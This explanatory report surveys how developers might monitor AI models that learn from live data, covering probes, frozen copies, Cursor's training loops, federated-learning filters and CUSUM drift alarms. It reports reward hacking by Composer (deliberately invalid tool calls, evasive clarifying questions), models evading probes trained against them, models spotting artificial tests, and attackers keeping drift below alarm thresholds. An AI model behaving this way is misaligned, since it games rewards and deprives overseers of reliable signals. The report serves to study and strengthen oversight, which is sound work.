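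The harmful content also stayed readable. New linear probes had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 on the models trained with refitted probes, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. For dishonesty, the figures were 0.98 to 0.99 after training and 0.99 before. Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness method and found that the original probe fell to 0.64 on Mistral and 0.52 on Llama. The results are compatible because Libon and colleagues count a concept as readable if a new probe can detect it. To benefit from this, an overseer has to fit a new probe with labelled examples.

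Despite their better scores, the models rarely refused harmful requests openly, and many of their replies were garbled or treated the request as something innocent, such as a question about cooking.

### Keeping the probe on a frozen copy

The developer can instead keep a copy of the original model with its weights fixed. The current model writes a reply, the copy processes the same text, and the old probe reads the copy's activations. Further training can't make the probe outdated, because it doesn't change the copy. The current model can change the score only by writing something different.

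Goodfire reported in February 2026 that it had used such a probe as a reward to reduce hallucinations (invented facts), and that the method kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. More surprisingly, it reported that the probe could still detect hallucinations when run on the trained model. This is a developer's claim about its own method, and its essay gives no figures for the probe's accuracy.

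Fel and colleagues later reported that a reward from a frozen copy reduced the harmfulness score of answers from about 0.7 to 0.01 on both models, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 for Libon and colleagues' method. The frozen copy protected the probe better than the models' behaviour. The original probe's AUROC on the trained models was 0.84 and 0.85, but the models answered only 80% and 86% of a set of safe questions that sounded risky, down from 98%. With much longer training, their answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which earned good scores without being useful.

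A frozen copy used for monitoring is effectively a text classifier. It can't detect anything that the current model represents but doesn't write down, such as a backdoor whose trigger nobody has typed. If users have taught the current model a cipher, the copy won't have learned it, so a probe on the copy may miss harmful text written in that cipher. To find out what the current model has learned, a developer still has to examine that model.

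### Should anyone train on internal signals?

Libon and colleagues cite a 2025 post by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, "The Most Forbidden Technique", as the case for never training on interpretability signals. A model trained this way may learn to evade the tool without behaving any better, and overseers could then no longer rely on the tool. The runs with fixed probes show that this can happen. Libon and colleagues also cite the researcher Neel Nanda, who argued in 2026 that the possible benefits and the risks both justify more research.

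The best argument for such training comes from cases where people can't find the problem in the data. Fel and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on preference data that made it more sycophantic, although a language model judged fewer than 1% of the examples to be sycophantic. Filtering the data and penalising individual replies helped little. Penalising the model when its preferences depended on an internal sycophancy direction kept sycophancy near its earlier level, and the model still gained the intended skills. The original probe's score fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a new probe still scored perfectly.

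Goodfire proposes that developers use some interpretability tools for training and reserve others for testing. This makes sense, but the reserved tools may not be independent of the ones used in training. In the harmfulness experiments, training against a probe at layer 19 also damaged the original probes from about layer 6 onwards, so holding back a second probe from a neighbouring layer would have given little protection.

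Frequent refitting might also push a model to encode a feature in a form that linear probes can't read. In a small artificial network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly located and erased the linear trace of an unwanted feature. When they did this at intervals of 20 steps or more, the network rebuilt a trace that a linear probe could read. At intervals of 10 steps or fewer, linear probes found almost nothing, but a nonlinear probe recovered the feature almost perfectly and the network still used it. Libon and colleagues saw no such effect in their language models after 50 steps, so it may not occur in practice. But a model that learns from live data would be under this pressure for much longer. Composer's five-hour loop would produce 400 new checkpoints in under three months, as many as there were updates in the longest Mistral run in the table.

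For a live system, the cautious choice is to keep at least some monitoring probes out of training and to fit new ones regularly. The favourable results cover short runs and few traits, and they mostly show that a concept can still be read by someone who has the labels needed to find it.

### What refitting takes on a live system

After each update, or each group of updates, an overseer could proceed as follows:

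1. Run a fixed set of labelled texts through the new model and apply the old probe.
2. If the probe still ranks them well but the false positive rate has changed, set a new threshold.
3. If the ranking has become worse, fit a new linear probe on some of the texts and test it on the rest.
4. If that fails too, try a nonlinear probe or a different layer.

The labels remain valid when the weights change because they describe the texts. Libon and colleagues reused their labelled answers for every refit and only had to recompute the activations. But the set has to be large enough to reveal a drop in the tool's performance. With 250 harmful and 250 harmless texts, a measured AUROC of 0.87 has a margin of error of about 0.03 either way, so a smaller drop could easily be due to chance.

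The labels also have to come from people or from a model that doesn't learn from the same stream. If the learning model labels its own examples and gradually becomes more tolerant of flattery, each new probe will learn that tolerance from the labels.

Probes take less time to update than feature dictionaries. Libon and colleagues trained their linear probe for 2,000 steps after each model update, which is little work for such a small classifier. Refitting an autoencoder takes millions of activations, and a person or another language model then has to recheck the labels. A five-hour loop might leave time to retrain the probes but not to review thousands of features carefully.

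Refitting can also hide slow drift. Suppose the overseer resets a flattery probe's threshold after each update so that it flags 5% of the model's latest replies. The model could become more flattering every week, and the probe would still flag 5%. Refitting also makes running totals unreliable, because scores from the old and new probes aren't on the same scale. To make the scores comparable, the overseer can run both probes on the same checkpoint before retiring the old probe.

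Thresholds should therefore come from a fixed set of texts, and the overseer should keep the original model for comparison. The texts will become outdated as users bring new subjects and attackers find new disguises. People can add newly labelled examples, provided they keep the old ones and report results for old and new examples separately, since a change in the test could otherwise look like a change in the model.

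## How are updates checked in systems that already learn from live data?

Almost all the evidence on probes, gradients and weight differences comes from laboratories. A few systems do train on live data, and some of their developers have described how they check the results. Those who work on language models describe checking only outputs. In federated learning, where users' devices do the training, the operator can examine the weight changes, but the usual filters measure only how unusual a change is.

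### Cursor's two training loops

Cursor has published two accounts of online learning from live use, one about its autocomplete model, Tab (September 2025), and one about Composer (March 2026). Its procedures may have changed since then. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the coding app became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

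Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75·p − 0.25·(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The model therefore learns to stay silent when the chance is below 25%.

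Cursor changed Tab itself to reduce weak suggestions, instead of training a separate small model to hide them, because Tab already had a detailed representation of the code. An earlier filter in GitHub Copilot was a separate model with 11 named inputs, such as the programming language, and people could have read its few weights directly. Jain presumes that Tab now represents the chance of acceptance internally, but leaves that "up to the optimizer". A probe for it would be unusually easy to train, since users label suggestions by accepting or rejecting them and Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

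| | Tab, September 2025 | Composer, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per cycle | 1.5 to 2 hours | About 5 hours |
| Reported effect | 21% fewer suggestions, 28% higher acceptance rate | 2.28% more edits kept, 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, 10.3% less delay |
| Tests before each release | None described | Several test suites, including CursorBench, Cursor's own coding benchmark |
| Inspection of weights or activations | None described | None described |

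Each Composer cycle starts with billions of tokens of conversation, and Cursor deploys the new checkpoint only if the tests show no significant regressions.

A slow check would disrupt this kind of training. Reinforcement learning's standard gradient formula is accurate only for replies that the current model wrote, so Cursor has to release each new version to users to get data for the next update. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on replies from older versions would be harder and would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. If an overseer held a checkpoint back for a day, training would have to pause or continue on replies from an older version.

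### The reward hacking that Cursor found

Jackson and colleagues describe two tricks that Composer learned. The first involved tool calls, the commands a model writes to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded every training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward.

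If success earns 1 and failure −1, an honest attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success earns −0.6 on average, so training makes honest attempts less likely. The program removes broken calls before training, so they are not penalized. Because the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to 1, broken calls become more likely as honest attempts become less likely. Someone who screened the training examples would have found no broken calls. Cursor solved the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures.

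The second trick was to avoid risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so Composer wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward gave it no reason to stop asking. The share of replies with edits would have dropped sharply if staff hadn't noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. Tab's reward is also zero for doing nothing, but Cursor wants Tab to hold back.

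Both habits probably reached some users before Cursor corrected them, since the loop learns from what deployed versions do. The account doesn't give the number of updates that passed before anyone noticed.

The second case is good evidence for simple output monitoring, because counting edits was enough to find the problem. But someone had to think of counting them, and the count can't distinguish questions that clarify the request from questions that avoid the work. A probe might distinguish them if Composer's activations encode that it is likely to fail, though Cursor doesn't report testing this.

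Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also easier to catch, because real users have work to do and complain when the model cheats. Complaints are unlikely to expose behaviour that users enjoy, however, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update. Cursor's comparisons of versions on live users have the same weakness, since they measure whether people keep the edits and seem satisfied.

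Tests on artificial tasks have a different weakness, which is that the model may recognise that they are artificial. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and then tries tricks that it wouldn't use in production. He was talking about reinforcement learning in simulations, not live updates, but a model that can recognise an artificial environment might also behave unusually well in a release test.

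### Newer tools for live training

Other developers can now build similar loops. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* documents a setup for coding assistants modelled on Cursor's. The setup trains a model on accepted and rejected suggestions, returns the updated model to the assistant to collect more feedback, and then compares its acceptance rate with the old model's. The new model goes into production if its rate is higher. The final test therefore measures the same thing as the reward, and some users receive updated versions before that test.

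Trajectory, a start-up that retrains open models for other firms, opened its platform to the public in November 2026. Lawyers, doctors and other specialists can define what counts as good work, and the platform uses their criteria to train models. According to UA.News, Trajectory's co-founder Michael Elabd argues that this human involvement makes the approach safer than fully autonomous self-improvement. Specialists may well notice a bad contract analysis that an ordinary user would accept. But they too judge the model's work, and could miss a change that their criteria don't cover.

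Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Staff would then have fewer conversations per version in which to notice a problem.

### Filtering updates in federated learning

Federated learning trains a shared model while keeping the training examples on users' devices. Google has used it to improve word suggestions on its phone keyboard. In each round, the server sends the current weights to a group of phones. Each phone trains a copy on its own data and returns the change in weights, and the server adds the average of these changes to the shared model. If the server filters the changes before averaging them, it can block a harmful one before it affects the shared model, which would meet the strictest standard for a timely warning.

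A plain average gives every participant too much power. If nine phones send a change of 1 for some weight and a tenth sends −100, the average is −9.1. Krum, a filter that Peva Blanchard and colleagues published in 2017, limits this influence. It assumes that at most f of the n updates are bad, and works as follows:

1. Compute the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, keep the distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours.
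3. Add these distances to get the update's score.
4. Apply the update with the lowest score and ignore the others.

The method's guarantee requires n to be greater than 2f + 2. Suppose six phones each send a single number and the server allows for one bad update, so that it uses the three nearest neighbours:

| Update | Squared distances to the three nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 | 0.21 |
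| 1.1 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 1.2 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 1.4 | 0.04, 0.09, 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 2.0 | 0.36, 0.64, 0.81 | 1.81 |
| −5.0 | 36.00, 37.21, 38.44 | 111.65 |

Krum applies the update of 1.2. A plain average would have given 0.28, because the −5.0 pulls it down.

The update of 2.0 may come from an honest user who writes in a language few others use. Training on unusual text produces an unusual weight change, so this user's update gets a high score in every round and the shared model never learns from it. Multi-Krum, a variant that averages several low-scoring updates, uses more of the data but still favours the majority. A looser filter would include more minority users but also make attacks easier. Researchers mostly test these filters in simulations that divide a public dataset among imaginary users, so the detection rates depend on how different the researchers make the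 honest users from one another.

Krum can also miss a harmful update whose overall distance from the other updates looks normal. Suppose an update covers a million weights, and honest updates vary at random by about 0.001 in each. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 1,000,000·2·0.001² = 2, and random variation changes it by about 0.003. A harmful shift of length 0.03 adds only 0.03² = 0.0009, too little to notice. But honest updates vary by only about 0.001 along the harmful direction, so the shift is 30 times the normal variation in that direction.

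An overseer who had prepared that direction in advance, as with contrastive weight vectors, could therefore catch an update that Krum would accept. A real attacker's shift might not lie along any prepared direction, and honest updates are not independent random numbers. But the calculation shows how much information a filter like Krum discards by measuring only distances between weight changes, with no indication of what those changes would teach the model.

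### When encryption hides the individual updates

A weight difference can reveal something about the data that produced it, so the operator of a federated system may not want to see individual updates. In 2017, Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google described a practical form of secure aggregation, which gives the server only the sum of the updates. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number. One phone adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the number cancels out in the sum.

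For example, phones A, B and C have updates of 1.0, 1.2 and −5.0. A and B share the number 40, A and C share 15, and B and C share 30:

- A sends 1.0 + 40 + 15 = 56.0
- B sends 1.2 − 40 + 30 = −8.8
- C sends −5.0 − 15 − 30 = −50.0

The total is −2.8, the same as for the original updates, but nobody can tell from the three messages that C's update was the odd one. Real systems use much larger random numbers and a way to recover the sum when a phone disconnects. Krum doesn't work on these messages, because the distances between them don't reflect the distances between the original updates.

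One compromise is to add up the updates in small groups and compare the groups. But a group can hide a harmful update, just as a large batch can hide a harmful example. Even in a group of 20, an update that differs from the average by 5 times the normal variation would hardly make the group stand out. Another option is for each phone to prove that its update is within a size limit without revealing the update. This stops anyone from sending an extreme value such as −100, but not a small harmful change.

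Composer doesn't face this obstacle. Cursor collects the conversations centrally and computes the update itself, so it could in principle examine each example's gradient. A company that kept the conversations on its customers' machines to protect their code couldn't do this.

### Explaining change in models that learn from data streams

Researchers have studied online learning for much longer in small models than in language models. The small models typically predict an outcome, such as a household's energy use, from a table of named features, and they learn from each new record as it arrives. The relation between the features and the outcome can change, which researchers call concept drift. During the pandemic lockdowns, for instance, people's energy use changed drastically.

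Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2022), in *Agnostic Explanation of Model Change based on Feature Importance*, proposed explaining only the difference between the old and the new model. Their method has five steps:

1. The model predicts the outcome of each new example before training on it, and a drift detector watches for a significant change in accuracy.
2. After an alarm, the method collects the next few hundred examples.
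3. It measures how far the new model's predictions differ from those of a saved reference model, and continues only if the average difference exceeds a threshold.
4. It shuffles the values of one feature at a time and measures how much the new model's error rises. This rise is the feature's importance. It then subtracts the importance the feature had for the reference model.
5. The new model becomes the reference.

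In their first experiment, models classified objects by size, colour and shape. After 1,250 examples, the researchers replaced the rule "small and red" with "medium or large". Across 100 repetitions, the importance of size rose from about 0.15 to 0.44, while the importance of colour fell from 0.15 to zero. The drift detector sometimes raised false alarms, but the threshold in the third step filtered them out.

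A second experiment used imaginary loan applications with nine features. The original rule depended on age and salary, and the new one on age and education. The figures are averages for a random forest:

| Feature in Muschalik and colleagues | Importance before | Importance after | Role in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 0.256 | 0.034 | Dropped |
| Education | 0.012 | 0.316 | Added |
| Age | 0.167 | 0.301 | In both rules |
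| Commission | 0.096 | 0.024 | In neither |

The method detected that education had replaced salary in the rule, but the importance of two other features also changed. Commission mattered at first because it depended on salary in the simulated data, so the model could use one in place of the other. Age became more important even though it was part of both rules. Muschalik and colleagues advise caution with such readings unless the model is very accurate. An overseer who didn't know the true rule might have spent time investigating commission.

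This method reports late, because it has to collect 300 to 1,000 examples after each alarm, and it can't detect another change in the meantime. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022), in *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)*, removed the wait by updating the importance after every example:

new importance = (1 − α)·old importance + α·(error with the feature replaced − normal error)

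The replacement value comes from an earlier example, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly older examples lose weight. If a feature's importance is 0.15, α is 0.1, and replacing the feature's value raises the prediction error from 0 to 1, the new importance is 0.9·0.15 + 0.1·1 = 0.235. A smaller α makes the importance estimate steadier but slower to react. With α = 0.01, the estimate takes about 69 examples to move halfway to its new level after a sudden change.

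In one example using electricity data, the model adapted to drift without any visible change in performance. The earlier method would probably have missed this because it relies on changes in accuracy.

*Explaining Change in Models and Data with Global Feature Importance and Effects*, a 2024 workshop paper by Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, applies the same update rule to two other kinds of explanation. One allows for features that depend on each other, as salary and commission do. The other shows how the average prediction changes as a feature's value changes. The paper presents a framework but no experiments. According to the paper, the choice of replacement values substantially changes the result: values drawn without regard to the other features reveal more about the model, while realistic combinations also reflect patterns in the data.

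### Why the small models don't settle the matter

All these methods are behavioural tests because they change the model's input and measure its output without examining its internals, although they give more detail than a single accuracy score. The toy model with two weights at first wrote attack code only for people who claimed to be security professionals, so removing the claim turned compliance into refusal. After the third update, removing it made no difference. An importance score for the claim would have fallen from 1 to 0, which would have explained the change clearly, but only once the model had begun to write attack code for everyone.

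The method is also hard to apply to conversations because they have no fixed features. For a loan application with nine columns, it needs one extra prediction per column at each step. Replacing random words in a conversation would mostly produce nonsense, so somebody has to define the properties that matter, such as whether the user sounds like an evaluator, and then vary them in realistic prompts. The small models also receive the correct answer after each prediction, which live conversations seldom provide. Muschalik and colleagues expect neural networks to be harder to explain, because gradient descent tends to turn one black box into another.

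The basic idea could still be useful for a language model if the developer chose a few properties and replaced the error with a measure of behaviour. For example, Cursor could test each new Composer checkpoint on pairs of equally clear requests, one easy and one hard, and record how often it asks a question instead of editing. If the gap in this rate between easy and hard requests grew from one checkpoint to the next, staff would see a sign that the model was avoiding work, which they couldn't see from the overall share of edits.

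## Could every update be checked in time, and how often would the alarm be wrong?

Cursor has about five hours to test each new version of Composer. If a model were updated every few minutes, there would be far less time, and a service with a separate model for each user would have far more versions to check. No developer appears to have published what it would take to inspect a model's internals after every update, so any estimate has to start from assumed figures.

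### One shared model or a million adapters?

Suppose a shared model has 70 billion weights of 2 bytes each, and the developer updates it every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Each checkpoint is a 140-gigabyte copy of the weights, so saving every one would take about 40 terabytes a day. The developer could instead keep every checkpoint for one day and one per day for the 30 days before that. Those 318 checkpoints would take about 45 terabytes in total, which is affordable for a company that can train such a model.

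Now suppose each user has a LoRA adapter of rank 16. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the adapter has 2·16·4,096 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of the matrix's weights. At the same share of the whole model, one adapter would take about 1.1 GB, so storing a single version of each adapter for a million users would take 1.1 million GB.

Checking also takes computing time. Running text through a model requires roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. If a check covers 1,000 texts of 500 tokens, it needs 7·10¹⁶ operations, and a processor that performs 4·10¹⁴ per second would take about three minutes. The table compares the two designs:

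| Assumed system | One shared model | One million adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Updates per day | 288 | 1,000,000 (one per user) |
| Storage for the current version | 140 GB | 1,100,000 GB, plus the shared 140 GB |
| Processors needed around the clock for checks | 0.6 | About 2,000 |
| False alarms per day, if the monitor flags 1% of harmless updates | 3 | 10,000 |

For the shared model, eight processors working together could finish the check in under half a minute, well before the next update. For the adapters, a shorter check would help, such as one with 115 prompts, the number used by the monitor that tracked seven traits during fine-tuning. At 50 tokens per prompt, that check would need about 23 processors instead of 2,000. These estimates leave out the time needed to refit probes. They also leave out recalibration, which for WeightWatch can take tens of thousands of conversations per version.

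The number of updates could become much larger. Chan imagines a future in which every Fortune 500 company has a model that updates every minute, for a total of 720,000 updates a day. She also imagines one in which half of all adults have an assistant that keeps learning about them. She considers current evaluations too expensive to repeat continually. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is more hopeful about checking a model's internals. For example, if researchers knew which 50 features make a model refuse dangerous requests, an overseer could check those features after every batch. The initiative acknowledges that mature tools for this don't exist.

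The model may also adapt to the tests if it is tested frequently. The developer can reduce this risk by testing a copy that isn't learning and keeping the test conversations out of the training data.

### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose one update in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor flags 95% of harmful updates and 1% of harmless ones. With 288 updates a day, the shared model would produce:

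- false alarms: 288·0.9999·0.01 ≈ 2.9 a day
- real alarms: 288·0.0001·0.95 ≈ 0.027 a day, or one every 37 days

Only about 0.9% of the alarms would be real, so staff would investigate about 105 false alarms for each real one. The monitor would still save a lot of work, because without it they would have to check 10,000 updates to find a harmful one. But after 105 false alarms in a row, staff may not look closely at the next alarm.

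The result depends heavily on the share of updates that are harmful, which nobody knows for live systems. If an attacker raised that share to one in 100, about half of the alarms would be real. At one in 10,000, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095% for half of the alarms to be real. To measure a rate that low, a developer would need months of updates. The system would take 104 days to produce 30,000 updates, and if the monitor raised no false alarms on that many harmless ones, the developer could be 95% confident only that the rate was below 0.01%.

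A second check on flagged updates is more practical. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its errors independently, the two together would catch 90% of harmful updates and raise one false alarm every 35 days. Almost half of the remaining alarms would be real. Two probes that read the same activations would probably make many of the same mistakes, so a behavioural test seems a better second check.

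However, a behavioural test may wrongly clear a harmful update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports experiments with ordinary fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical advice. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, two AI scorers could not distinguish its answers from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when up to three-quarters of the training data was harmful. Internal readings tracked the learned change closely, but they also responded to harmless fine-tuning. The paper therefore recommends comparing them with readings from a matched fine-tune on harmless data. A developer with a live stream doesn't have that comparison, so in this case the internal check would tend to raise false alarms, and a behavioural check of its alarms would tend to reject the real ones.

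The effect of a false alarm depends on how the developer responds. If the developer stopped the shared model's learning for a two-hour review after every alarm, learning would be on hold about 19% of the time. Discarding every flagged update instead would lose only about 1% of the harmless ones and require no reviewers. With a million adapters, the developer would have little choice but to discard flagged updates, because spending two hours on each of 10,000 daily false alarms would take 2,500 full-time reviewers.

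Automatically discarding flagged updates does more harm if the same users trigger the alarm repeatedly. A security firm's legitimate work may resemble an attack every day, and the model would then never learn from that firm.

### Detecting a slow drift

A monitor that discards suspicious updates can't stop a drift made up of updates that look normal. Suppose each update raises a trait score, such as a projection onto a flattery vector, by 0.002 on average, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.01. The rise from a single update is too small to notice against that noise. After 400 updates, the score has risen by 0.8 on average, while the noise in the total has a standard deviation of only 0.01·√400 = 0.2. The 400 updates would take 33 hours at one every five minutes, or 83 days at one every five hours.

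A plain running total is not enough, because its noise keeps growing and will eventually carry it past any fixed limit. Factories have long had the same problem with machines that slowly go out of adjustment. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of lecture slides, explains the standard solution, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954:

S(n) = max(0, S(n−1) + x(n) − k)

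To calculate x(n), the overseer takes the latest change in the score, subtracts the change that is normal for a harmless update, and divides the result by the noise's standard deviation. The overseer then adds x(n) to a running sum, subtracts a small allowance k, and resets the sum to zero if it is negative. If the sum exceeds a threshold h, the overseer raises an alarm. Harmless noise keeps bringing the sum back towards zero, but a steady drift makes it climb. With k = 0.1, for example, x(n) values of 0.5, −0.8, 1.2 and 0.4 give sums of 0.4, 0, 1.1 and 1.4.

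The best k is half the drift that the overseer wants to detect. In the example, the drift is 0.002/0.01 = 0.2, so k = 0.1. The choice of h determines how often false alarms occur. Bourazas gives an approximation for the average number of updates between them:

interval ≈ (e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / (2k²), where b = h + 1.166

Replacing k with k minus the drift, here −0.1, gives the average number of updates needed to detect the drift. For the assumed drift, the formula gives:

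| Threshold h | Updates between false alarms | Updates to detect the drift | Rise in the score by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 200 | 54 | 0.11 |
| 14.8 | 1,000 | 111 | 0.22 |
| 25.5 | 10,000 | 217 | 0.43 |
| 36.9 | 100,000 | 330 | 0.66 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by only about 110 more updates. In the third row, the fast system would raise a false alarm every 35 days and detect the drift after 18 hours. A five-hour loop would raise a false alarm every 5.7 years but take 45 days to detect the drift.

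CUSUM catches the drift much sooner than an alarm that considers one update at a time. If that alarm went off whenever a change exceeded three standard deviations, it would produce a false alarm every 741 updates and take 391 updates on average to catch the drift. A CUSUM with the same false alarm rate would take about 99.

A more sophisticated rule wouldn't shorten the delay much. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) notes that no detector can beat certain lower limits on the delay, and that CUSUM approaches them when false alarms are rare. A more precise measurement would help more. If the noise were half as large and the overseer adjusted k and h to match, the 217 updates in the third row would fall to about 71.

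If all the noise came from measurement error rather than real changes in the model, the overseer could also compare the current model directly with the original. The error in that comparison would stay about the same size no matter how many updates separated the two.

### Why a real drift alarm would be less reliable

The table assumes that the noise in each update is independent of the noise in the previous one. In live learning, users may bring similar topics for several hours, and momentum carries part of one update into the next. Bourazas gives an example in which moderate positive correlation shortens the average time between false alarms from 200 observations to 38. The usual remedy is to predict each value from the previous ones and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors.

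A slower drift is harder to catch. If the score rose by only 0.0005 per update, the CUSUM in the third row would take about 2,100 updates to raise an alarm. By then the score would have risen by 1.07, more than twice as far as under the faster drift. An attacker who knew the settings could keep the drift this slow.

Deciding which changes are normal may be the hardest part. In experiments rather than deployment, *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how far models moved from their original versions as they learned a series of tasks. It used KL divergence, a measure of how differently two models predict the next word, on a fixed set of texts. Gemma's divergence was already 3.0 after the first task and peaked at 8.0. Qwen and Llama stayed closer to their originals for two tasks, then moved sharply while learning a set of numerical problems.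 The Oxford Martin initiative suggests requiring a new evaluation whenever a model moves too far from the tested version. Such a rule could trigger an evaluation simply because users had brought a new kind of task.

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated agents with changing memories. They found that a monitor with a fixed baseline flags legitimate learning, while one with a moving baseline can adjust to a slow attack and miss it. They suspect that every monitor faces this choice.

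The alarm's thresholds may also stop working as the model changes. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies drift within long conversations, where the weights stay fixed. The researchers developed a CUSUM rule on GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to two other models. It detected the drift in six of 18 conversations with Llama-3 70B and one of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A model that has learned for months might differ less from its original version than these models do from one another, but its overseer would still have to retest the thresholds.

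### Could a monitor predict where the model is heading?

CUSUM detects a drift that has already begun, whereas Pacchiardi and colleagues would like monitors to predict one. They accept that nobody can fully test a general-purpose system after every change if it learns separately for each user. They propose to study how such systems can change over time and then forecast how each deployed system will change.

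Developers would first let copies of the system learn in a sandbox over many sessions. Some copies would receive inputs written by evaluators, including attacks. Others would talk to simulated users who react to their answers, or choose their own next tasks. At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch off learning and test each copy. This would produce many records of a copy's state, what it experienced next, and how it behaved afterwards. Developers would train a predictive monitor on these records to estimate how a deployed system would behave after its next inputs or many sessions later, and how uncertain each estimate was.

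Such a monitor needs similar systems with similar experiences to end up behaving similarly. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that this may not hold. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a small difference ε grows exponentially:

difference after t updates ≈ ε·e^(λt)

If ε is one millionth and λ is 0.1 per update, the difference reaches 1 after about 138 updates. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 69 updates.

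Some evidence weighs against the most pessimistic version of this. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) changed one of two identical networks very slightly, then trained both on the same data in the same order. In an image classifier that started from random weights, changing a single weight at the start led the two networks to different solutions. Changes made a little later had much less effect, and networks that had already been trained on other data were far more stable. The distance between the two networks' weights did not grow exponentially in their test. But stability varied with the task, and longer initial training sometimes made language models less stable. The researchers compared weights, losses and internal activations, but did not compare harmful behaviour.

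*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) looks at behaviour after ordinary fine-tuning. Misalignment generally increased as the training loss fell, and different learning schedules led to similar results, which is encouraging for forecasting. But a superficial detail can matter a lot, as answer length did for Rao and colleagues. The effect of length is regular rather than chaotic, but a sandbox whose simulated users write much longer or shorter messages than real ones could still produce wrong forecasts.

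A sandbox may also miss rare outcomes. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe attractors, patterns of behaviour that a system tends to settle into from many starting points. Every sandbox run could settle into a harmless attractor even if a different history would lead to a dangerous one. If 300 random runs all ended well, the true share of bad outcomes could still be about 1%, or 10,000 among a million separately learning assistants. Even this estimate assumes that the simulated histories resemble real ones.

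Developers could also make learning easier to predict. The paper suggests using update rules that bring slightly different models closer together instead of driving them apart, and limiting how much a system can learn before its next full evaluation. It reports no experiments with either proposal.

### Holding, rolling back and retraining

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends change detection for deployed models. The possible responses to an alarm that it lists include recalibration, human review, switching to a fallback system and suspending one feature. If the model's weights are changing, the developer can also hold back an update, return to older weights or train the model further to correct it.

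Holding back a single update is the easiest response because the weights haven't changed yet. A drift alarm comes after updates have already been applied, so the developer has to decide how far to roll back. CUSUM can guide that choice because the drift probably began just after the sum was last at zero. With the settings in the third row of the table, rolling back to that point would typically discard around 200 updates, which is most of a day's learning in the fast system and about six weeks' in a five-hour loop. All users would lose the improvements from those updates if they shared a model, but only the affected user would if each had a separate adapter.

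The developer also has to save and restore the optimizer's running averages. AdamW keeps two of these per weight, each taking 4 bytes, so they take 560 GB for the assumed model, four times as much as the weights.

Subtracting only the harmful update can give the wrong weights, because later updates depend on it. The toy model with two weights started at (0.5, −0.3) and reached (0.85, 0.05) after three updates on the same example. Subtracting the first update, (0.2, 0.2), gives (0.65, −0.15), but training on the example only twice would have given (0.8, 0.0). Subtraction removes too much because the first update had already moved the weights much of the way toward fitting the example, which made the second and third updates smaller.

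A better method is to go back to the old checkpoint, remove the harmful examples and train on the rest again. This recovers most of the useful learning but takes about as much computing as the original training. It works less well for reinforcement learning, because the saved replies come from versions of the model that no longer exist. If the cause was a reward that favoured flattery, the developer also has to change the reward first, or the model will learn to flatter again.

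Training the current model on good examples avoids losing what it learned since the last clean checkpoint, but may only hide the problem, since some misbehaviour can remain and appear only in response to certain cues. A developer who still has a clean checkpoint should usually go back to it. If the drift began before the oldest saved checkpoint, the developer has to choose between corrective training and going back to the original release.

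Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest circuit-breakers that pause or roll back learning automatically. Pausing seems safe to automate. A rollback after a false alarm would discard useful updates, so it makes sense for a person to confirm the problem while learning is paused.

### What privacy prevents

To confirm an alarm, staff may have to read the conversations that caused it. In the five-hour loop, the drift alarm would take 45 days on average to go off, so if the developer had promised to delete conversations after 30 days, the first two weeks of evidence would be gone. The developer could keep only each example's scores, which are enough for CUSUM, but staff couldn't tell from the scores alone whether a rise in flattery came from an attack, a faulty reward or a change in what users wanted.

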